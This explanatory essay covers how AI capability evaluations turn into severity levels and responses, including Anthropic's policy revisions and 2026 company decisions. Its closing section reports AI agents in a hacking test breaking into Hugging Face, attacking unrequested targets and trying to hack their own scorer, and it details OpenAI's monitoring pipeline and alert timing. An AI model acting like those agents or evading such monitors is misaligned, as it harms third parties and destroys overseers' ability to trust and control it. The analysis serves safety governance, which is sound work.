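Company definitions describe abilities in words, and testers produce percentages. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out one way to connect the two. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, proposes these steps:

1. Build a set of tasks for one capability, such as exploiting software flaws, and sort them by difficulty. Each task needs a clear score and conditions that others can reproduce.
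2. Run each task several times, because models perform inconsistently.
3. Calculate the success rate at each difficulty level and plot the results as a curve. It usually starts near 100 percent, falls through a middle zone and ends near zero.
4. Choose a cutoff in advance, such as 10 percent. The difficulty at which the curve crosses the cutoff is the model's capability level.
5. Compare the levels for several capabilities with a threat model, an account of how an attack would work and what it would require.

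Suppose a model succeeds on 98 percent of attempts at difficulty 1, then 90, 55, 12 and 2 percent at difficulties 2 to 5. With a 10 percent cutoff, it counts as able to handle difficulty 4, but with a 50 percent cutoff, only difficulty 3. Someone who wanted a lower rating could get one by raising the cutoff, so it matters that testers set it before seeing the scores.

Irregular's example cutoff of 10 percent makes sense when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). If one failed attempt would alert the defenders, a higher cutoff is more appropriate. A single cutoff for every threat will therefore be wrong for some of them.

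An attack can often succeed in more than one way, and each way requires its own combination of skills, with a minimum level for each skill. Under Irregular's method, a model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one combination.

A small gain in capability can cause a large jump in risk when an attack requires several skills. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to the threat of fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. Irregular notes that if the model also learns the basics of exploiting flaws and moving between machines, the same emails pose a much greater risk. Averaging scores across skills would miss this, because a high score for emails would offset the lack of a skill the attack requires.

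The method relies on two hard human judgments, so two careful teams could give the same model different levels. People must rate the difficulty of the tasks, and tasks that are hard for humans may be easy for a model. They must also write the threat models, which Irregular says should reflect each organisation's own concerns.

### Scales of harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through them in order:

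1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does the incident fall outside the scope of the rules, as some military uses do?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
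6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the case, send an alert or discard the case. Severe harm that spreads across borders leads to escalation.

An incident that meets the third criterion triggers escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify this on the grounds that there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but not what the thief does with them. The rule is modeled on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox. By contrast,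 Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. In one of the incidents that led to an alert, researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On the five-level scale, the team rated the actual harm 2 to 3 and the harm attackers could have done 4 to 5. A scale based only on actual harm would have missed most of the incident's severity.

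The trial also exposed a weakness in the severity scale, which has no rule for adding categories of harm together. One case involved sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another involved psychological harm to chatbot users. Both scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated at the severity step once assessors grouped the individual events. The scale alone seems unable to produce that result, so the assessors probably relied heavily on their own judgment.

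These criteria apply to incidents in real use. A pre-release test finding that a model can assist with weapons is not a reportable incident, though the reasoning behind the third criterion applies equally to it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used another five-level scale to rank expected harm. Theirs was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at each level within five years. The scale covers ten areas of harm, with these example thresholds for the top levels:

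| Level | People | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A $50 billion loss does not fall into any level under these figures. The "severe" level is also very broad, covering both an attack that kills a few hundred people and one that kills 900,000.

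The thresholds also equate lives and money at very different rates. The Delphi scale's catastrophic level pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. SB 53 pairs 50 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion, or $20 million per person. OpenAI pairs thousands of casualties with hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million per person. Nobody meant these ratios as prices, but they affect which events reach the highest level. On the Delphi scale, a cyberattack that costs $200 billion and kills nobody is catastrophic, but if financial losses are ignored, a biological attack that kills 500,000 people is only severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds at each level may not be equivalent.

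A single severity score can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition. These estimates are more relevant than the severity scores to readers mainly concerned with disaster. All of these figures are expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below the 10 percent mark they use for comparison.

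### What nuclear, terrorism and pandemic scales show

Other fields have used numbered severity scales for decades. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

Tenfold steps between levels leave room for large errors in the estimates. If events are spread evenly across a step, doubling an estimate moves it into the next level only about 30 percent of the time, whereas with twofold steps it would do so every time. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, one Japanese agency estimated the radioactive release at 370,000 terabecquerels and another at 630,000. Both figures were well above the tens of thousands needed for level 7, so the disagreement did not affect the rating.

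Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident at 5 on 18 March and did not raise it to 7 until 12 April. Most of the release had happened by the first date, so the change mostly reflected a revised estimate rather than a worsening accident. But a jump of two levels could easily look like a new disaster or an admission that officials had played down the old one. An early rating should be marked as provisional and published with the estimate behind it, so that people can see why it changes.

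The highest INES level is 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima share it even though Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactivity. An event that causes no release or exposure can reach only level 3, even if a single further failure would have caused an accident. That limit is reasonable for a scale meant mainly to inform the public about events, but a similar scale for AI could never rank an alarming test result high, because no harm has occurred yet. Tenfold steps would also be hard to copy for capability, because there is no unit, like deaths or dollars, for measuring one model as ten times more capable of an attack than another.

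The US colour-coded terror alert, which ran from 2002 to 2011, had five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The government never used green or blue, and it used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. Otherwise, the level was always yellow or orange.

Incentives explain much of this. An official who lowered the alert shortly before an attack would take the blame, while everyone shared the burden of an alert kept too high. The replacement system, introduced in 2011, began with two alert levels, elevated and imminent, and gave each alert an expiry date, so officials had to justify extending an alert rather than ending it.

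An expiry date would suit some AI levels better than others. If a model gets a provisional rating because tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, that rating could expire unless further tests support it, provided someone is required to run them. A residual risk rating can fall as safeguards and outside defences improve. A model does not lose a confirmed capability after six months, so a capability level should fall only if new evidence shows that the original finding was wrong. AI scales can still get stuck at one level, as the terror alert did. If every new model is rated High, a company needs a higher level or a separate measure of residual risk.

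The World Health Organization's 2009 pandemic phases measured how far a new influenza virus had spread between people and regions. Phase 6, the highest, meant sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. When WHO declared phase 6 for H1N1 influenza on 11 June 2009, it also described the pandemic's severity as moderate. The declaration fit the definition, but many people took the highest phase to mean the deadliest disease, and some governments had tied vaccine contracts to it. Critics later accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Because the phases did not measure severity, WHO could not lower the phase just because most cases turned out to be mild. Its 2013 guidance separated the global phases from assessments of severity.

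Capability levels can be misread in the same way. At OpenAI, "Critical" describes what a model can do, whether or not it has been released, but the word sounds like a description of present danger. Publishing a residual risk rating beside the capability level would make the distinction between ability and danger clear. The terror alert's unused colours also suggest that a scale needs only as many levels as there are different responses, and OpenAI's removal of the low and medium levels is consistent with that.

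### Comparing levels between companies

The companies' levels do not match even where they describe the same danger. All three have a threshold for models that can help with biological weapons, short of inventing a new weapon or doing the work alone.

| | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | Anthropic, known weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | People with basic technical backgrounds |
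| What they can do | Create a known threat | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Create or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI | Not stated in the definition |

A model that could help novices make a pathogen but not spread it might be rated High by OpenAI but fall below Anthropic's threshold. At Google DeepMind, its classification would depend on an estimate of expected harm, which requires assumptions about how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

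The gap between the companies' thresholds is easier to quantify for AI research. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress for a year, the company could cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, which requires a fivefold speedup. A superhuman research agent would also qualify as Critical. Google DeepMind requires only "substantially" faster progress. OpenAI measures the speedup against its pace in 2024, while Anthropic measures it against the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI.

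Sometimes a model has no level to compare, as with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues could still compare it directly with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 32-step network test. A regulator that wants to know which of two models is more dangerous should therefore ask both companies for results on the same test, run with the same tools and token budget, before looking at the names of their levels.

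## How responses are matched to severity

A severity level matters only if it leads to an action. The actions a developer can take form a response ladder, from further testing to withdrawing a released model.

| Rung | Harm it prevents | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | None directly, but it helps in choosing the other rungs | Staff time, computing power, some delay | Yes, apart from the time |
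| Monitoring | Misuse that takes long enough for someone to notice | Reviewers' time, less privacy for users | Yes |
| Stronger refusals | Misuse by people who can't get round the filters | Blocked requests from legitimate users | Yes |
| Access for vetted users only | Misuse by anonymous customers | Lost sales, exclusion of people with good reasons | Yes |
| Tighter security | Theft of the weights, tampering | Engineering effort, slower research | Yes |
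| Notifying government | Harm that outside defenders can stop if they have warning | Lost confidentiality, possible intervention | No |
| Delayed release | Misuse by customers, for as long as the delay lasts | Revenue, position against rivals | Yes, apart from the time |
| Paused training | Dangers from a more capable model, even inside the company | The company's lead, idle staff and chips | Yes, apart from the time |
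| Withdrawal | Further misuse through the developer's own service | Disruption for customers who rely on the model | Yes, but earlier harm remains |

Cost rises roughly from top to bottom, but the rungs also prevent different harms. Stronger refusals won't help if someone steals a model's weights, because the thief can remove them, and tighter security won't stop customers from misusing the model. So a company has to work out how a harm would happen before it can tell which rungs would help, and it will often need several at once. Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons, for example, combine classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security for the weights.

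Making a model's refusals hard to get around takes a lot of work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, lists what staff had to do. They had to build classifiers into the live product, keep their running costs low, answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering the model used the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like its policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

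Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data can leave its systems, which slows the theft of anything as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from duller security improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

Notifying government requires little of a company at first, but the company cannot take back a warning, and officials may respond by restricting the model. The warning also lets people outside the company prepare. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for detecting an attack early.

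Developers that delay or pause training lose ground because competitors keep going. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month gap.

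### Published weights and dangers before release

Most of the graduated responses are available only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on a private computer and retrain it to remove the refusals. The developer can take down its download page and revoke the licence, but it can't find or disable the copies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that such models presumably cannot meet the standard Anthropic recommends even for known weapons.

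A mistaken test result is therefore much worse for a model whose weights have been published. A company can still restrict access to a model it hosts if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests showed. It can't do this after publishing the weights, so its assessment has to hold for any tool or technique people later use with the model. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best score on one coding task when Anthropic changed the scaffold, and outsiders could find a similar improvement in a published model long after its release.

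Other dangers exist before release. Someone can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. A misaligned model can do damage while only the company's own staff use it. Anthropic warns in its policy that a system used widely inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence used to judge its safety. A model can also speed up AI research without leaving the company's data centre. Delaying the release prevents none of this, so the developer has to act during development. It can tighten security before training starts, limit what the model may do internally, or pause. Lotz reports one such measure, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable.

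### What makes a response proportionate

Anthropic says that risk governance should be "proportional", a word with a fairly exact meaning in law. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union, among others, apply three tests to a measure that restricts people's rights:

- **Suitability:** the measure works, at least in part.
- **Necessity:** no milder measure would work as well.
- **Balance:** what the measure achieves justifies its cost.

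Suppose tests show that a model could coach amateurs through making a known pathogen, and the company considers postponing the release. Postponement is suitable if the main worry is misuse by customers, but not if it is theft of the model. It is necessary only if filters and customer vetting would give weaker protection. Even then, the company has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the delay for people with harmless uses for the model.

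These tests were designed to stop governments from doing too much, but an AI company under commercial pressure is at least as likely to do too little. Germany's Constitutional Court has a converse rule that a state with a duty to protect people must provide at least a minimum of protection. A response to a dangerous capability should satisfy both the tests and this rule.

Karnofsky's own standard is close to the balance test. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and argues that disproportionate safeguards backfire by taking safety staff away from more important work, tempting people to meet the letter of a rule instead of its purpose, and turning others against safety measures in general. These are good reasons to consider the burden on business, but applied literally, his ratio would favour the least burdensome measures however great the danger, because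 the first small precaution usually reduces risk the most for the burden it imposes. It is better to compare the extra burden of each step up with the extra harm it prevents.

### A rule for choosing a rung

A simple formula makes that comparison. For each rung r, add the cost of the rung to the loss the developer should still expect after taking it, and choose the rung with the lowest total:

C(r) + p × L × (1 − e(r))

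Here C is the cost of the rung, p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and e is the share of that loss the rung averts. Take four options, with L set at 100 and costs in the same units:

| Option | C | e | Total at p = 2% | at 5% | at 30% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | **2.0** | 5.0 | 30.0 | 80.0 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | **4.5** | 22.0 | 57.0 |
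| Restricted access | 5 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 | **14.0** | 29.0 |
| Pause | 20 | 0.95 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 21.5 | **24.0** |

As the danger becomes more probable, the best choice (in bold) moves up the ladder. A step up pays for itself when the extra loss it averts is greater than its extra cost, which happens once p exceeds

(difference in C) / (L × difference in e)

From no action to monitoring, that is 1 / (100 × 0.3), or 3.3 percent. From monitoring to restricted access it is 4 / (100 × 0.4), or 10 percent, and from restricted access to a pause it is 15 / (100 × 0.25), or 60 percent. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, each switching point falls to a tenth of its value:

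| Step up | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No action to monitoring | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Monitoring to restricted access | 10% | 1% |
| Restricted access to pause | 60% | 6% |

A developer facing a large enough loss should therefore act even after a reassuring test. In the earlier example, a clean result on a good test left a 2.4 percent chance that the model was dangerous. At that probability, the developer can do nothing if the loss would be 100, but should restrict access if it would be 1,000. A positive result left a 47 percent chance, which warrants restricted access at the lower loss and a pause at the higher one. So the right response to a "cannot rule out" finding depends on the chance of danger and the size of the loss.

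The rule also gives the value of more testing. At a probability of 10 percent and a loss of 100, monitoring and restricted access each have an expected total of 8. Suppose the developer runs the good test before choosing, then restricts access after a positive result and does nothing after a clean one. The expected total falls to 5.25, so the test is worth running if it adds less than 2.75 to the total, counting any harm that happens in the meantime. With weak elicitation, the test is worth only about 1.4.

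### What the formula leaves out

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that AI is too unpredictable for governments to plan by ranking risks on likelihood and impact. They instead rate the actions a government could take. For each crisis scenario, raters ask whether an action applies, whether the government could carry it out in time, and whether anything could replace it, then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. In a pilot, institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 possible actions, and at most two people rated each, so it mainly demonstrates the method.

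Some of this uncertainty does not affect the choice of response. With a loss of 100, restricted access is the best option at any probability between 10 and 60 percent, so people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree on what to do. With a loss of 1,000, the range shrinks to 1 to 6 percent, and few people could say with confidence whether a probability is 4 percent or 8.

The value of e can be wrong too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report of that name, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If restricted access averts 40 percent of the loss instead of 70, it is never the best option in the example, and the developer should go straight from monitoring to a pause at a probability of about 29 percent. A company that overestimates an intermediate safeguard may therefore rely on it when a stronger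 response is needed.

The formula also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. A company bears the cost of its own pause, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. If the company counts only a tenth of the loss, L falls from 100 to 10, and no probability short of certainty justifies anything beyond monitoring. This is a reason to let someone outside the company influence the choice, even if the company's estimates are honest.

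The formula also leaves out reversibility. It compares options as if the developer could choose only once, but a reversible step taken today leaves room for a better decision later, and that flexibility has value in itself. Because the formula takes an average, it gives no special weight to extinction or other unrecoverable losses. Some people would give up much more than the formula allows to avoid even a small chance of such losses.

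### Automatic triggers or judgment

Someone has to decide how far the company may depart from a response it chose in advance. An automatic trigger is an if-then commitment that allows no discretion. Alternatively, people can weigh the evidence when it arrives.

Triggers are attractive because a company will be under the most pressure when it has to act. A valuable model is finished, competitors are close, and staff have strong incentives to find the evidence reassuring. If the rule is published, the company must either follow it or openly admit to breaking it. Mowshowitz sees this as the main purpose of Anthropic's old safety levels. He adds that if a company only has to convince itself that a model is safe, it can always do so when the model is important enough.

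Karnofsky agrees that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but he argues that requiring a burdensome response biases the finding that triggers it. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed the next thresholds, unless it could protect the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought such models were reasonably likely within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in time. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though he was not a disinterested judge.

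In the example above, with a 47 percent chance of danger and a loss of 100, restricted access is the best response under the formula, at a cost of 5. If the company's policy requires a pause instead, at a cost of 20, the company has an incentive to find that the model has not crossed the threshold, because that finding saves it 15. If the policy had more steps, the company would gain less by denying that the model had crossed any one threshold.

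With a sharp threshold, a small difference in an estimate can also change the response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the automated research threshold on 15 July. The threshold requires AI progress at twice the normal pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so an automatic pause at 2 would depend on an arbitrary choice between estimates.

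Triggers have worked better when the response was feasible. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), which was a demanding but achievable target. When the company turned to defending its model weights against states, the goal seemed remote and the urgency disappeared.

In a comment on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold harmlessly, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a company to treat an obviously risky model just below a threshold as though it had crossed it. He would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count.

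As with "cannot rule out" findings, the case for acting without debate is strongest for responses that are easy to carry out and reverse, and a company gains little by denying a finding that triggers only those. More burdensome responses require judgment, but the company should not be the only judge, because it has the most to gain from leniency when the stakes are high.

### Anthropic's version 3

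Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, moved a long way from triggers towards judgment. Its central table has three columns. One lists capability thresholds, another gives Anthropic's own plans whatever its rivals do, and the last sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Version 3.4, in force since July, has these entries:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
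|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument, but covering well-resourced groups |
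| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs, assess alignment systematically, and test safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

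Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and for misaligned AI. It states no such expectation for new weapons or automated research, where the recommendations are most demanding. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic itself will presumably decide whether its arguments are strong. METR found that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion about Opus 4.6 on inadequate evidence, which suggests that this self-assessment is a real weakness.

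Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in the same revision, had always been conditional. Williams and Freund, writing for themselves on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explain that the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy therefore started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others did not keep up, while version 3 starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them in certain circumstances.

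An appendix sets out three such circumstances. In the first two, a "highly capable" model means one that crosses the automated research threshold.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
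- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

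None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, though it has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Both commitments to delay also depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies' models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can therefore proceed when it is unsure about a competitor, whereas uncertainty would be a reason for caution if a threshold counted as crossed whenever a company could not rule that out.

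Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect. Some people had relied on the old promise and lost trust in the company, and other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. It still sets its own goals and mostly evaluates its own work. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they say, Anthropic ought to press harder for regulation. Amodei has since partly addressed that last complaint by proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), legislation that would include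 testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

On closer study, Williams and Freund took a more positive view. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and its new Risk Reports cover some models that only staff use and explain why the company goes ahead. They saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but invoke the exception when the promise became inconvenient, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last, but said the outcome would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted.

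Events since then give each side some support. Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold, based on what it expects of future models. According to Karnofsky, declaring the equivalent threshold crossed under the old policy would have meant a pause or slowdown, so being candid seems to have become easier. But Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding, which is what people who wanted a fixed response had feared. Anthropic has also slowed down without any trigger. It has delayed training and, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models.

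### Marginal risk

The case for carrying on when rivals are careless depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model averts less harm. If 60 percent of the harm a safeguard would otherwise prevent happens anyway because attackers switch to a rival's model, each e in the worked example falls to 40 percent of its former value. With a loss of 100, monitoring is then worthwhile only above 8.3 percent and restricted access only above 25 percent, and a pause is never worthwhile.

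This can be correct about one company's influence, but every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent if none of the models is available and 6 percent if one or more are. When all five are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the chance at 6 percent. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though together they have added five percentage points.

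The baseline for comparison can also shift over time. If each new model is compared only with the last, small increases in danger can add up to a large one that the developer never had to justify. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses, prevents this. A footnote in Anthropic's policy likewise measures help with new weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

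Anthropic's policy limits its own use of the argument. If the company finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, approval must come from above the chief executive. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

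These rules make the argument visible, but every company can still make it. A developer should at least have to show that the rival model is available to the same attackers, gives them comparable help and is no better protected. A company with a capability that nobody else has released can't show this, so the argument should not help the leading developer. Even for the others, it is a much better reason to forgo a long unilateral pause than to drop a filter that costs little to run.

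### Stepping back down

Developers say far more about when they will add safeguards than about when they may remove them. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. Anthropic's policy commits it to keeping its protections at least as strong over time and includes no test for relaxing them.

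A lack of proof that the danger is real should not be enough to justify relaxing safeguards, since that same uncertainty was the reason for tightening them. A year without misuse is also weak evidence that a model would be safe without filters and monitoring, because those safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

Three kinds of evidence would be better grounds for lifting a safeguard. A more realistic test with full elicitation could show that the model lacks the capability after all. Defences outside the company might have improved, for example if software makers have fixed the flaws that the model could exploit. Or the developer could show that a milder safeguard now works as well as the current one, which would then fail the necessity test. A rival's release of an equally dangerous model should count for little, for the reasons already given.

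Relaxing a response requires evidence strong enough to bring the probability of danger back below the switching point. After a positive result on the good test, one clean repeat lowers that probability only from 47 percent to about 16 percent, which is still high enough to justify restricted access at a loss of 100. A second clean repeat lowers it to about 4 percent, but only if the tests don't share blind spots. It also makes sense to lift a restriction at a lower probability than the one that triggers it, for instance 5 percent rather than 10, so that small changes in the estimate don't keep switching the restriction on and off.

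A developer can relax safeguards gradually, first for a few vetted users and then for everyone, and restore them if monitoring finds problems. It should also have to explain its decisions. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic staff consider loosening a classifier, someone often points out that they will have to justify the change in the next update of a published safeguards report. He thinks this discourages risky changes without ruling out sensible ones. Publishing a model's weights can't be done gradually. It permanently removes almost every safeguard at once, so it needs the strongest evidence.

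## What AI companies did with alarming results in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a powerful model on safety grounds and said so publicly. The best documented case is OpenAI's Astra, which went from first suspicion to public release in four weeks. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident at the time, so the effects of that incident need to be separated from those of the concerns about Astra.

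### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. They ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra. According to Amodei's account in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that scored them.

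Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards, the ones that apply to customers, as part of its testing procedure. The company also wasn't monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards and believes they would have prevented the break-in.

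Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off, since a model that refuses hacking tasks won't show how well it can hack. But this makes a capability test one of the riskier ways to use a model, because the test environment's containment has to prevent the harm that refusals normally would. After containment failed at OpenAI, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

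### Astra, from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of the company's cyber scale, and it announced this the next day. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

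According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's framework commits it to pausing development of a model that reaches Critical while it works out further protections. OpenAI's actual pause was narrower and let work that met the controls continue. On 18 August, OpenAI said some Astra training and testing was going ahead in secured environments, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting to move there.

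The same announcement disclosed the two-week training pause and said that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token.
2. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.
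3. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system.
4. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step treats "cannot rule out" as a reason to stop, which is easy to defend when the pause does little harm and can be reversed. The timing is less reassuring, because the two half-hours could add up to an hour before anyone intervenes, far longer than the researchers needed to get into Moltbook's database. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI later described monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

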